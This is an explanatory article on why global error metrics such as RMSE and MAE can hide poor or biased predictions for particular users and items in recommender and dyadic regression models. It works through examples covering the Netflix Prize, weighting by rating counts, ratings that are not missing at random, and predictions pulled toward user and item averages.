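# Why global error metrics such as RMSE and MAE can hide unfairness to particular users and items in recommender and dyadic regression models

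## What do RMSE and MAE report when every prediction concerns a pair?

Dyadic regression is the task of predicting a real number for a pair of entities. A film service predicts how many stars a user will give a film. A cancer researcher predicts how strongly a drug will slow the growth of a cell line, a population of tumour cells kept alive in a laboratory for testing. An economist predicts the value of the goods one country will export to another. People who build such models usually judge them by a single error averaged over all test pairs, most often the root mean squared error (RMSE) or the mean absolute error (MAE). That average can be low even when the predictions for particular users, films, drugs or countries are poor, or are consistently too high or too low.

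### Dyadic data

A dyad is a pair of entities with a value attached to it. *Dyadic Regression* (2019), a survey chapter on econometric methods, describes dyadic data as outcomes that reflect pairwise interaction among sampled units, with trade between countries as a leading example. *Network Data* (2019) traces the trade example to the economist Jan Tinbergen, whose 1962 analysis of trade flows is still the prototype for much empirical work on the subject.

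Recommender researchers call the two sides of a dyad users and items. The terms also apply in other fields. For example, cell lines can be treated as users and drugs as items. In trade, both sides are countries, and order matters because Chile's exports to Germany differ from its imports from Germany.

Dyadic data fit into a grid, like this invented one for film ratings. A dash marks a pair with no known value, and round brackets mark ratings that the evaluator withholds from the model to test it.

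| | Titanic | Alien | Fargo | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe | 4 | (3) | – | 2 |
| Ana | – | 5 | (4) | 4 |
| Ben | 5 | – | 3 | (3) |
| Mia | (1) | 4 | (5) | – |

Real grids are far emptier. In the Netflix data described below, 98.8% of the cells have no rating.

In dyadic regression, the same entity appears in many cells, whereas each row of data in ordinary regression usually concerns a different person or thing. Standard econometric methods typically assume a random sample of separate units, and *Network Data* calls these methods ill-suited to pairs. For economists, the main problem is judging how much confidence an estimate deserves when many observations share a country. The repetition also matters to anyone who relies on the predictions, because if a model has learned something wrong about Mia, the mistake can affect every prediction involving her.

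### Two averages over pairs

Write $r_{ui}$ for the observed value of user $u$ and item $i$, $\hat r_{ui}$ for the prediction, and $T$ for the set of test pairs. The two metrics are

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(u,i)\in T} |\hat r_{ui} - r_{ui}| \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(u,i)\in T} (\hat r_{ui} - r_{ui})^2}$$

Suppose a model makes these predictions for the five bracketed ratings in the grid:

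| Pair | Observed | Predicted | Error | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe, Alien | 3 | 3.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ana, Fargo | 4 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, Heat | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Mia, Titanic | 1 | 3.0 | +2.0 | 2.0 | 4.00 |
| Mia, Fargo | 5 | 4.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The absolute errors add up to 4, so the MAE is 4/5 = 0.8 stars. The squared errors add up to 5.5 and average 1.1, so the RMSE is √1.1, or about 1.05 stars. The RMSE is higher because squaring gives large errors more weight. The two-star error on Titanic accounts for half of the absolute total but almost three quarters of the squared total. The two metrics are equal only when every error has the same size.

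MAE and RMSE don't depend on the sign of each error or on which user and item it belongs to. Mia's two ratings account for three of the four stars of absolute error, but both metrics would be the same if those two errors had belonged to different users. RMSE is higher when the same total absolute error is concentrated in fewer pairs, but it isn't affected by whether those pairs share a user.

### Matrix factorisation

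Many of the models that researchers compare by these metrics are forms of matrix factorisation, which *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) explains with a user called Joe and the film *Titanic*. The average rating over all films is 3.7 stars. *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 stars more than the average film, and Joe, a critical viewer, tends to give 0.3 stars less than the average user, so a first estimate is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9. A model that stops there is a mean-effects predictor. It accounts for how generously Joe rates and how popular the film is, but not for whether the film suits Joe. Matrix factorisation adds a correction for this. It learns a vector, or short list of numbers, for every user and every item, and the entries might come to correspond to something like seriousness or the amount of action. Multiplying the two vectors entry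 by entry and adding up the products gives the correction for that pair. If Joe's vector were (−0.6, 0.5) and that of *Titanic* (1.0, 0.2), the correction would be −0.6 + 0.1 = −0.5, and the prediction would drop from 3.9 to 3.4. In symbols, $\hat r_{ui} = \mu + b_u + b_i + p_u \cdot q_i$, where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $b_u$ and $b_i$ are the user and item offsets, and $p_u$ and $q_i$ are their vectors. Training looks for the offsets and vectors that minimise the sum of squared errors on the known ratings, plus a penalty on large values that keeps the model from fitting noise.

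Apart from the penalty, then, the training objective is the squared RMSE on the training ratings, up to a constant factor. Training minimizes more or less the same average that the evaluator later reports on the test ratings.

### How a contest made RMSE the standard

On 2 October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, released 100,480,507 ratings that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films. It offered a million dollars for a method that would cut the error of its own system, Cinematch, by ten percent. Netflix withheld the ratings of another 2.8 million customer-film pairs and scored contestants' predictions for them by RMSE (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012, *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*). Half of those pairs determined the public leaderboard rankings, and the other half decided the prize. Cinematch had an RMSE of 0.9525 on the deciding half, so the target was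 0.8572. In July 2009 the team BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos reached 0.856704, and another team, The Ensemble, reached 0.856714. The rules counted only four decimal places, so the teams tied, and the prize went to BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos because it had submitted twenty minutes earlier.

Simpler predictors help put these RMSE values in context. On a comparable set of ratings, Feuerverger and colleagues report an RMSE of 1.1296 for predicting the overall mean every time, 1.0528 for predicting each film's average, and 0.9841 for a mean-effects predictor. The winning Netflix Prize entry, which blended a very large number of models, improved on the mean-effects predictor by about 0.13 stars. Competitors worked for much smaller gains. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019) recall in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines* that a difference of 0.01 counted as large, and that the field needed a year to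 get from 0.8712 to 0.8616.

Researchers kept using the Netflix contest's approach after the prize was awarded. *Recommender Systems* (2012), a review, notes that the Netflix data quickly became a standard in data mining and machine learning. According to *Recommender systems in industrial contexts* (2012), RMSE gained popularity after the contest, and people very often assumed that a lower RMSE or MAE meant better recommendations. In *A Comparative Study of Collaborative Filtering Algorithms* (2012), Lee, Sun and Lebanon observed that most papers in the area used a single evaluation measure to argue for their algorithm. Years later, Rendle and colleagues found that RMSE was still commonly used to compare new methods on MovieLens 10M, another film-rating dataset. The usual test set was a random tenth of all ratings, in which users who rate many films supply most of the pairs.

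*Netflix winners losers* (2007), a researcher's blog post from the contest's second year, complained that a "lonely RMSE or MAE" does not show how the predictions spread around the mean or how the error changes over time. Recommender research has since moved away from these metrics, though mostly for a different reason. *Recommender Systems* (2023), an introductory text, explains that the field now tends to treat recommendation as ranking items, and that many current algorithms produce scores that cannot be read as ratings, so measuring their error in stars makes no sense. This shift is of little help to economists and cancer researchers, who often need the predicted value itself.

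### Three ways to be unfair to an entity

Suppose four users each rated the same four films 2, 3, 3 and 4 stars, and a model made the predictions below. Signed bias is the average of prediction minus observed value.

| User | Predictions | MAE | RMSE | Signed bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2.1, 2.9, 2.9, 4.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Dev | 2, 4, 2, 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Eli | 1.5, 2.5, 2.5, 3.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
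| Fay | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0 |

The MAE over all sixteen pairs is 0.40 and the RMSE is 0.56. Dev, Eli and Fay could each make a different complaint, but none of the complaints depends on sex, age or ethnicity, the kinds of categories that much fairness research is about. Rampisela (2026), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, sorts fairness measures by whether they concern users or items, and by whether they compare groups or individuals. Group fairness means, for example, that users of different ages get equally good recommendations. Individual fairness means that similar users or similar items are treated equally, and unfairness to a single user or item falls under this category.

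Dev's complaint is that the model is less accurate for him than for Cora. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Rastegarpanah, Gummadi and Crovella, 2018) calls this kind of inequality individual unfairness and measures it by computing each user's mean squared error, then taking the variance across users. Here the four users' errors are 0.01, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.50, and their variance is about 0.041. Only the spread counts, so a model whose every prediction was off by two stars would get a perfect score of zero. The measure works for items in the same way.

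The group version pools the errors of each group and takes the variance across groups. If Cora and Dev belong to one group and Eli and Fay to another, the pooled errors are 0.255 and 0.375, and the variance falls to 0.0036, less than a tenth of the variance across individuals. Most of the inequality is within the groups, so comparing the groups misses it. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point with inequality indices that economists use for incomes. With a suitable index, total unfairness is exactly the sum of unfairness between groups and unfairness within them. An algorithm that minimises only the unfairness between groups can increase the unfairness within them, and even the total. The paper's experiments concern classifiers, but the same decomposition applies to errors in stars.

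Every prediction for Eli, by contrast, is half a star too low, which shows up as signed bias. Signed bias can exist even when error is equal across users. If the model predicted half a star too low for everybody, all users would have the same MAE and all would have a signed bias. The harm depends on which side of the dyad has the bias. If a service only ranks films for Eli, his bias does no harm, because subtracting half a star from every film's predicted rating doesn't change their order. But a film whose predictions are half a star too low for all users ranks lower on everybody's list, and a drug with the same kind of bias looks weaker than it is on every cell line.

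*Beyond Parity* (Yao and Huang, 2017) defines a group counterpart called "value unfairness", which is the gap between a disadvantaged group's average signed error and an advantaged group's on each item, averaged over all items. If a course recommender underestimates female students' preferences by half a point and overestimates male students' by half a point, value unfairness is 1. "Absolute unfairness", which compares only the size of the two groups' average errors, is 0. Because both measures use group averages, they can miss errors that affect individual users such as Eli. If predictions for a course are half a point too high for half of a group and half a point too low for the other half, the group's average error on that course is zero. Neither measure reflects these errors, even though the model may be wrong in a consistent direction for each member.

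Fay's case is the hardest to detect because her MAE, RMSE and signed bias are identical to Dev's, so even a separate error report for every user would not tell the two apart. The model predicts Fay's average every time, so it is exactly right about the two films she found ordinary and a full star wrong about the one she disliked and the one she loved. Dev's errors are on the ordinary films instead. The tendency of predictions to lie too close to the averages of the user and the item is called eccentricity bias. It causes errors on unusual pairs, such as a harsh critic and a film they adore, or a usually weak drug and the one cell line it works on.

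Comparing demographic groups is a poor way to find this problem, because the difference between good and bad predictions lies within Fay's own ratings, not between her and other users. The problem can still overlap with demographic unfairness. Yao and Huang simulate a course recommender for a population in which 40% are women who do not enjoy science and engineering courses and only 10% are women who do. The recommender has no label that marks the smaller group. A woman in that 10% is unusual among the women in the data, and a model that pulled her predictions toward what most women prefer would underrate the courses that suit her. Here an error about unusual cases would also count as an error about women. Many dyadic data sets, such as those on drugs and cell lines, have no demographic labels that could reveal the problem.

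## How can a low average error hide users or items that are badly served?

Cora, Dev, Eli and Fay had four test ratings each, so they counted equally in the global error. But in real test sets, some people rate hundreds of films and others rate two, so a metric that averages over pairs gives the first group far more weight.

### How much each user counts

Write $e_{ui} = \hat r_{ui} - r_{ui}$ for the error on one pair, $N$ for the number of test pairs, $T_u$ for the test pairs of user $u$, and $n_u$ for how many of them there are. Adding up the squared errors user by user gives the mean squared error (MSE), which is the square of the RMSE:

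$$\text{MSE} = \sum_u \frac{n_u}{N}\,\text{MSE}_u \qquad \text{where} \qquad \text{MSE}_u = \frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{i\in T_u} e_{ui}^2$$

The global figure is therefore an average of the users' own errors, weighted by the number of test ratings each user has.

Each user's figure splits further. Let $\bar e_u$ be the user's signed bias. Any single error equals $\bar e_u$ plus a remainder, and the remainders of one user average zero. When we square the errors and take the average, the cross term vanishes and leaves

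$$\text{MSE}_u = \bar e_u^{\,2} + s_u^2$$

where $s_u^2$ is the variance of the user's errors. A probability lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare uses the same identity for any random variable: the mean of the square is the variance plus the square of the mean. Eli's squared error of 0.25 is all bias, and Dev's 0.50 is all variance. Hydrologists have a similar interest in what lies behind an average. Hodson, Over and Foks (2021), in *Mean squared error, deconstructed*, recommend splitting MSE into interpretable parts when comparing models, and do so for river-flow predictions at 1,021 gauging stations in the United States.

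Both steps also work for items. Every pair belongs to one user and one item, so the total error can be split by user or by item, and a film with thousands of test ratings has more weight in the average than a film with three.

Here is an invented test set of 1,000 ratings from seventy users, with the errors of an old and a new model:

| | Users | Test ratings each | Share of test pairs | MSE, old model | MSE, new model |
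|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy raters | 20 | 45 | 90% | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Light raters | 50 | 2 | 10% | 2.25 | 2.56 |

The old model's global MSE is 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 2.25 = 0.801, so its RMSE is 0.895. If every user counts equally, the MSE is (20 × 0.64 + 50 × 2.25)/70 = 1.79 and the RMSE is 1.34. The typical user's error is much higher than the global RMSE because 50 of the 70 users are light raters, who supply only 10% of the ratings.

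The new model lowers global RMSE by 0.06 stars, to 0.835. Competitors for the Netflix Prize considered an improvement of 0.01 large. But for the light raters, who are fifty of the seventy users, RMSE rises from 1.5 stars to 1.6. The root of the user-averaged squared error also rises, from 1.34 to 1.40.

The heavy raters have nine times as many test pairs as the light raters, so a one-point drop in the heavy raters' mean squared error (MSE) can offset a nine-point rise in the light raters' MSE. After the heavy raters' improvement, the light raters' MSE could have risen to 3.6, an RMSE of about 1.9 stars, before global RMSE returned to its original value.

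*Evaluating Recommendation Systems*, Shani and Gunawardana's guide to testing recommenders, describes the sign test, which counts the users for whom each model does better. If all fifty light raters fare worse under the new model and all twenty heavy raters fare better, the old model wins by 50 to 20. If the two models were equally good, a result at least that favourable to the old one would occur by chance about once in 4,500 tries. The sign test ignores how much each user gains or loses, but here it favours the old model, while RMSE favours the new one.

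Both averages are valid, but they measure different things. If heavy raters will also account for most future predictions, the average over pairs is a fairly good estimate of the error on the next prediction. The average over users estimates the error that a randomly drawn user can expect, which is why Shani and Gunawardana suggest it for unbalanced test sets. People go wrong when they read the average over pairs as the error a randomly drawn user can expect.

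A respectable global error puts no useful limit on the error for any one light rater. Consider an extreme case that no real model would produce. Suppose twenty-five of the light raters got predictions that were always wrong by four stars, the largest possible error on a five-star scale, and everyone else got perfect predictions. The squared errors would add up to 50 × 16 = 800, and global RMSE would be 0.894, almost exactly the old model's score. MAE would be 0.2 stars, which looks excellent.

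### The loss of sign

Suppose a model's two errors are +1 and +1 for one user, and +1 and −1 for another. Both users have an MAE and RMSE of 1, although the model consistently overestimates only the first. The decomposition into bias and variance shows the difference, because the first user has a bias of 1 and no variance, while the second has no bias and a variance of 1.

The difference matters most when someone adds up predictions. If an economist sums a country's predicted exports to 100 partners and every prediction is one unit too high, the total is 100 units too high. If each error is still one unit but the signs are random and independent, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically off by about 10 units, even though the MAE is the same.

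The sign of a single error also matters when overestimates and underestimates are not equally harmful. Shani and Gunawardana give the example of a service that rates items as disliked, neutral or liked, where recommending something a user dislikes is worse than missing something they like. They propose a penalty of 5 for predicting "liked" when the truth is "disliked", and 2 for the reverse. Both errors are two points in size, so they count equally in MAE and RMSE.

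The absolute value of a user's signed bias can never exceed that user's MAE or RMSE, so a user with an MAE of 0.3 stars cannot have a bias of 0.5 stars. A low global MAE or RMSE, however, does not guarantee a small bias for a user with few test pairs.

### One very large error

RMSE and MAE can rank two models differently when one model makes a rare but large error. Take four test ratings. Model A has errors of 2, 2, 2 and 0 stars, and model B has errors of 4, 0, 0 and 0. Model B has the lower MAE (1.0 against 1.5), but model A has the lower RMSE (1.73 against 2.00). Shani and Gunawardana give a similar example with a largest error of 3, but the arithmetic is wrong because model B's RMSE would then be 1.50 and it would be better on both metrics.

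A four-star error counts as much as sixteen one-star errors when errors are squared, and as much as four when their absolute values are used. But in a large test set, one such error has little effect even on RMSE. In the seventy-user example, one extra four-star error on a pair that the old model had got right would raise global RMSE from 0.895 to 0.904.

Squaring makes small, steady errors count for less. If a model is half a star too low on all sixteen of a user's films, the squared errors add up to 4, the same as for a model that is two stars off on one film and right about the other fifteen. The first model's MAE is four times as high. Someone who chooses RMSE because it exposes large errors loses some sensitivity to constant bias, the kind of error in Eli's predictions.

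### Pairs without a rating

Some users and items are left out of the test set. Gunawardana and Shani (2009), in *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics of Recommendation Tasks*, warn that dropping users or items with few ratings systematically biases the data. In the seventy-user example, dropping the light raters would cut the old model's RMSE from 0.895 to 0.80 without changing its predictions. *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) still applies such a threshold, using only MovieLens users with at least 40 ratings. It acknowledges that its test ratings are a sample of observed ratings, not of random exposure.

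That second limitation applies even when nobody drops a user. A test set contains only pairs for which someone supplied a rating, but a film service needs predictions for films a person has not rated. The test error is a fair estimate of the error on unrated films only if the missing ratings resemble the observed ones. A 2011 paper by Marlin, Zemel and two co-authors, also called *Recommender Systems*, gives an extreme example in which people only rate things they would give five stars. A model trained on these ratings learns to predict five every time, and its test error is zero. If all the unrated items would get one star, its error on them is the largest possible.

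Statisticians call data missing at random when the chance that a value is missing depends only on values we observe. Ratings break this condition if, for example, people avoid films they expect to dislike, because then the chance that a rating is missing depends on the rating itself.

The primary study of this in a working recommender is *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012), first presented in 2007. It recruited listeners of LaunchCast, Yahoo!'s internet radio service, in August and September 2006. Listeners could rate songs on a five-point scale to influence what their station played. The study analysed the 5,400 of its 35,786 participants who already had at least ten ratings on the songs in the study. Almost 65% of these said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. About 94% said they would very often rate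 a song they loved, compared with 78% for a song they hated and 37% for a song they felt neutral about.

The researchers then asked each person to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. Fours and fives were many times rarer than among the ratings the same people had chosen to give. A change of mood or standards doesn't seem to explain the difference, since in about 1,700 cases a person had rated the same song before, and the two ratings agreed well. The researchers estimated that a song had a 22.5% chance of having a rating if the listener would give it a five, and a 1.4% chance if the listener would give it a one. In the survey, most people said they readily rated songs they hated. This is consistent with the low estimate because the survey asked what people do when they hear a song, and listeners had already steered their stations away from music they disliked.

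Marlin and colleagues also trained models on the self-chosen ratings and tested them on the random songs. The best model that ignored how ratings come to be missing had an MAE of 1.21. A model that accounted for this had an MAE of 0.71, over 40% lower. However, the researchers had set the second model's observation probabilities using random-song ratings from 400 other participants, and much of the gain disappeared when the model had to learn those probabilities itself. Giving the first model more capacity lowered its error on the training ratings but slightly raised its error on the random songs.

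Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, tested models on songs that users had chosen to rate and on songs selected at random. On the songs users had chosen, the model that ignored why ratings were missing clearly beat the two that accounted for it. On the random songs, those two models did better. Anyone who selected a model by its error on the usual held-out ratings would therefore have chosen the one that did worse on songs users had not picked for themselves.

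The 1,000 songs in the LaunchCast study each already had at least 500 ratings, so the study provides little evidence about obscure songs or people who rarely rate songs. These items and users also have the least weight in a global average.

In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) measured the effect on a ratings grid with every value known. They filled the gaps in a MovieLens dataset with a matrix factorisation model, adjusted the ratings to a realistic spread, and revealed about 5% of the grid. Fours and fives were the most likely to be revealed, and the chance fell by a factor of four for each star below four. They then compared two artificial predictors that were right about most user-film pairs. Both wrongly predicted five stars for the same number of films, but one did so for films the user would give one star and the other for films the user would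 give four.

| Wrongly predicted as five stars | MAE, whole grid | MAE, revealed ratings only |
|---|---|---|
| One-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 |
| Four-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 |

The first predictor is about four times worse but looks more than fifteen times better on the revealed ratings, because its mistakes are on films that people dislike and therefore rarely rate. Reporting the error separately for each user would not solve this, because each user's test ratings are selected in the same way.

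There is a correction. If $P_{ui}$ is the probability that the rating for a pair is observed, dividing each observed error by $P_{ui}$ lets it stand in for the similar pairs that are missing:

$$\text{corrected MAE} = \frac{1}{\text{number of cells in the grid}}\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{observed}} \frac{|e_{ui}|}{P_{ui}}$$

An error with a one in fifty chance of being seen counts fifty times. In the simulation, where Schnabel and colleagues knew the probabilities, this weighting recovered the true values of 0.102 and 0.026 on average. With real data, someone has to estimate the probabilities, and the survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) notes that wrong estimates leave the result biased. Schnabel and colleagues found that even poor estimates did no worse in their simulation than ignoring the problem. No weighting can help with pairs that had no chance of appearing, such as a film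 the service never shows to a certain user.

Recent work suggests that the problem persists, although it concerns ranked lists rather than errors in predicted star ratings. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, ranked dozens of models by an ordinary test on sparse data, then again using much more complete feedback. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. On MovieLens, tau never exceeded 0.43. On KuaiRec, a short-video dataset with nearly complete feedback from 1,411 users on 3,327 videos, tau was negative for every test design they tried, ranging from −0.17 to −0.59. Selection may not be the only cause of these differences, because the MovieLens comparison relied on 51 people's stated interest in films, and the KuaiRec models had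 to treat the share of a video that someone watched as a rating.

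## Why do models pull predictions toward the averages of the user and the item?

Fay gave four films 2, 3, 3 and 4 stars, and the model predicted 3 for all of them. A poor model can make these predictions, but so can the best possible one if nothing in the data distinguishes the film she gave 4 stars from the one she gave 2.

### Dyadic mean value and eccentricity

Paz-Ruza, Alonso-Betanzos and colleagues, in *Beyond RMSE and MAE* (2024), measure how unusual a value is by its distance from what the user and the item usually get. Let $\bar r_u$ be the average of the user's known ratings and $\bar r_i$ the average of the item's. The dyadic mean value (DMV) and the eccentricity of a pair are

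$$\text{DMV}_{ui} = \frac{\bar r_u + \bar r_i}{2} \qquad \text{Ecc}_{ui} = |r_{ui} - \text{DMV}_{ui}|$$

In the grid of film ratings from the first section, Mia has one known rating, a 4 for *Alien*, and the known ratings of *Titanic* average 4.5. The DMV for Mia and *Titanic* is therefore 4.25, and the single star she gave the film has an eccentricity of 3.25. Here are all five test pairs, from least to most eccentric:

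| Pair | DMV | Observed | Eccentricity | Predicted | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Fargo | 3.75 | 4 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Ben, Heat | 3.50 | 3 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Joe, Alien | 3.75 | 3 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Mia, Fargo | 3.50 | 5 | 1.50 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Mia, Titanic | 4.25 | 1 | 3.25 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The errors grow with eccentricity, and the last three predictions all lie between the DMV and the observed rating. This is the pattern that Paz-Ruza and colleagues call eccentricity bias. It's a tendency over many pairs, so an exception like Ben's, where the prediction overshoots, doesn't rule it out. In its simplest form, predictions cover on average only a fraction $w$ of the distance from the DMV to the observed value:

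$$\text{average of } (\hat r_{ui} - \text{DMV}_{ui}) = w\,(r_{ui} - \text{DMV}_{ui}), \qquad 0 \le w < 1$$

The average error is then $1 - w$ times the eccentricity. Paz-Ruza and colleagues propose EAUC, a metric that summarizes in one number how error rises with eccentricity.

A value can be eccentric by this definition without being hard to predict, because the DMV differs from the estimate of a mean-effects predictor. If the overall mean is 4 and both a user and a film average 3, the DMV is 3, but the mean-effects predictor subtracts one star for the user and another for the film, predicting 2. A rating of 2 then has an eccentricity of 1, even though this simple baseline predicts it exactly.

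### What squared and absolute error reward

Suppose ten people have identical rating histories, so a model has to make the same prediction for all of them. Six give a film 5 stars, one gives it 4 and three give it 1. The mean of these ratings is 3.7 and the median is 5.

| Prediction for all ten | Mean squared error | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 (the mean) | 3.21 | 1.62 |
| 5 (the median) | 4.90 | 1.30 |

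A single prediction of 3.7 minimises mean squared error, and a single prediction of 5 minimises MAE. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out the general rule. Given everything a forecaster knows about a case, the mean of the possible outcomes (the conditional mean) minimises expected squared error, and their median (the conditional median) minimises expected absolute error.

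The mean and median coincide when the possible outcomes are symmetric around their centre, but otherwise they can be far apart. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset whose value is usually small and occasionally very large. One forecaster knew the process and always gave the true conditional mean, while another gave 0.05 every day. The constant forecast had a slightly lower MAE, 0.96 against 0.97, but a much higher mean squared error, 7.61 against 5.07. Switching from RMSE to MAE therefore doesn't protect unusual cases. In the film example, the switch moves predictions for the three people who disliked the film from 2.7 stars too high to 4 stars too high.

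A model that predicts conditional means also produces predictions that vary less than the outcomes. The ten ratings run from 1 to 5, while the ten predictions are all 3.7. In general, the errors of such a model are uncorrelated with its predictions, since any correlation would offer a way to improve them. The variances therefore add up:

$$\text{Var}(\text{outcome}) = \text{Var}(\text{prediction}) + \text{Var}(\text{error})$$

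Predictions can only be as spread out as outcomes if there is no error at all.

### The Gaussian case

The size of the pull is easy to work out when everything follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution. Let the observed value be the sum of an average, a signal and noise:

$$r = m + s + \varepsilon$$

Here $m$ is the average for the pair, which we can take to be the DMV. The signal $s$ is the part of the deviation from $m$ that can be predicted from the model's inputs, and the noise $\varepsilon$ is the rest. Signal and noise are independent, with means of zero and variances of 0.3 and 0.7. The best possible predictor outputs $m + s$, and its RMSE is √0.7, or about 0.84.

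Now take only the pairs whose value turned out to be 2 above the average. For these pairs signal and noise add up to 2, and the question is how much of that is signal. With normal distributions, the likeliest split is the one that minimises

$$\frac{s^2}{0.3} + \frac{(2-s)^2}{0.7}$$

The minimum is where $s/0.3 = (2-s)/0.7$, which gives $s = 0.6$. For normal distributions the likeliest split is also the average one. On these pairs, then, the best possible predictor is expected to predict only 0.6 above the average, and it misses by 1.4. For an outcome at distance $d$ from the average, the same steps give

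$$\text{expected miss} = d \times \frac{\text{noise variance}}{\text{signal variance} + \text{noise variance}}$$

The expected miss is the eccentricity times the noise share of the variance, which is 70% here. The fraction $w$ from the earlier formula is the signal share, which is 30%.

The formula gives the average signed error. Individual predictions for an outcome of 2 vary around 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.46. Pairs whose outcomes exactly equal the average still have a mean absolute error of about 0.37, because signal and noise happen to cancel in those outcomes. Outcomes more than 2 above or below the average make up less than 5% of all pairs but account for about a fifth of the total squared error.

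What counts as noise depends on the inputs, so the pull toward the averages is unavoidable only for a given set of inputs. *Predicting the global far-infrared SED of galaxies via machine learning techniques* (Dobbels, Baes and colleagues, 2019) splits outcomes in the same way when predicting the far-infrared light of 4,333 galaxies from light at shorter wavelengths. The noise there includes measurement error, but also real properties of a galaxy that shorter wavelengths don't reveal, such as where its dust lies relative to its stars. In film ratings, a viewer's mood is noise to a model that has no data on moods.

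### How much of a film rating is noise?

The 70% in the example is close to what the Netflix contest figures imply. Squaring the RMSE values gives an error variance of about 0.97 for the mean-effects predictor and 0.73 for the winning blend. The blend therefore explained about 24% of the variance that the user and film averages had left unexplained, and 76% remained. If the blend's predictions were close to conditional means, a rating two stars above the mean-effects estimate would typically have received a prediction only half a star above it. These percentages are approximate because the two RMSE values come from comparable but not identical test sets.

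Some of that 76% comes from raters' own inconsistency. In *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, Jasberg and Sizov (2017) had 67 people rate the same five film and television trailers five times each, with other trailers in between to make earlier ratings harder to remember. The five ratings were not all the same in 213 of the 335 person-trailer pairs. No model can predict such changes from a person's rating history, so the changes put a lower limit on RMSE that recommender researchers call the magic barrier. Jasberg and Sizov estimated this limit at 0.669 for the Netflix test data.

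Squared, that is 0.45, or about 46% of the variance that the mean-effects predictor leaves unexplained. By this estimate, even a perfect model would fall short of an unusual rating by almost half the distance between that rating and the mean-effects prediction. Better data or models might reduce the other 30 percentage points of the blend's shortfall. The estimate is rough because it assumes that Netflix customers rating films were as inconsistent as 67 crowdworkers rating trailers.

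### Causes that better models or data can remove

The penalty on large values in matrix factorisation, known as regularisation, pulls predictions toward the averages by design. The effect is easiest to see for a single user offset. If a user has $n$ known ratings that deviate from the film averages by $\bar d$ on average, and training adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the squared offset, the offset that minimises the total is

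$$b_u = \frac{n}{n+\lambda}\,\bar d$$

If a user rates every film one star below that film's average and $\lambda$ is 5, the model gives the user an offset of −0.9 after 45 ratings, but only −0.29 after two. The penalty on the learned vectors works in much the same way. *Probabilistic Matrix Factorization* (Salakhutdinov and Mnih, 2007) tested this on a small, sparse part of the Netflix data. For users with fewer than five known ratings, the paper's standard model performed virtually the same as predicting each film's average.

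Some caution about users with only two ratings is justified, since so few ratings are weak evidence of taste. Too much caution makes a model underfit, meaning it fails to learn patterns in the data. On the full Netflix data, Salakhutdinov and Mnih got an RMSE of 0.9253 with a moderate penalty and 0.9430 with one ten times as strong. With no penalty, the model reached 0.9258 before overfitting badly as training continued.

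They also showed that their standard model left information about users with few ratings unused. A modified version used the list of films each person had rated, on the assumption that people who rate similar films have similar tastes, and it did considerably better for these users. It reached an RMSE of 1.0510 even for new users whose star ratings the researchers had discarded, leaving only the list of films, compared with 1.0726 for the film averages.

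Other models pull predictions toward the mean because of how they compute them. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts the training cases into small groups and predicts the average of a group. Malhotra and Karanicolas (2020), in *A Numerical Transform of Random Forest Regressors corrects Systematically-Biased Predictions*, trained forests on noise-free artificial data in which eight inputs determined the outcome exactly. The forests still predicted too close to the mean. They traced this to the averaging within groups, which gives cases in the same group the same prediction even when their outcomes differ.

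They then stretched the forests' predictions away from the mean, using a curve fitted to the training data. On real datasets, covering subjects such as concrete strength and bicycle rentals, this lowered the mean squared error in six of seven cases and left it unchanged in the other. For aircraft wing noise, the error fell from 14.2 to 8.4. This suggests testing a model by stretching its predictions. If the squared error on new data falls, the original predictions were too close to the mean. Stretching can only raise the expected squared error of a model that already predicts conditional means.

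Noisy inputs are harder to deal with. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, simulated a straight-line relationship and added measurement error to the inputs. When the error was as large as the true spread of the inputs, predictions covered only half the distance from the mean to the true value. A neural network with over 4,000 parameters did no better than a fitted straight line, and changing the penalty's strength made no difference. More training cases of the same quality would not help either.

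Ting writes about astronomy, but a user average based on two ratings is also a noisy measurement. If the same reasoning applies, collecting more ratings from each user would reduce this part of the pull, but adding thousands of new users with two ratings each would do little.

### Do clustered values cause the pull?

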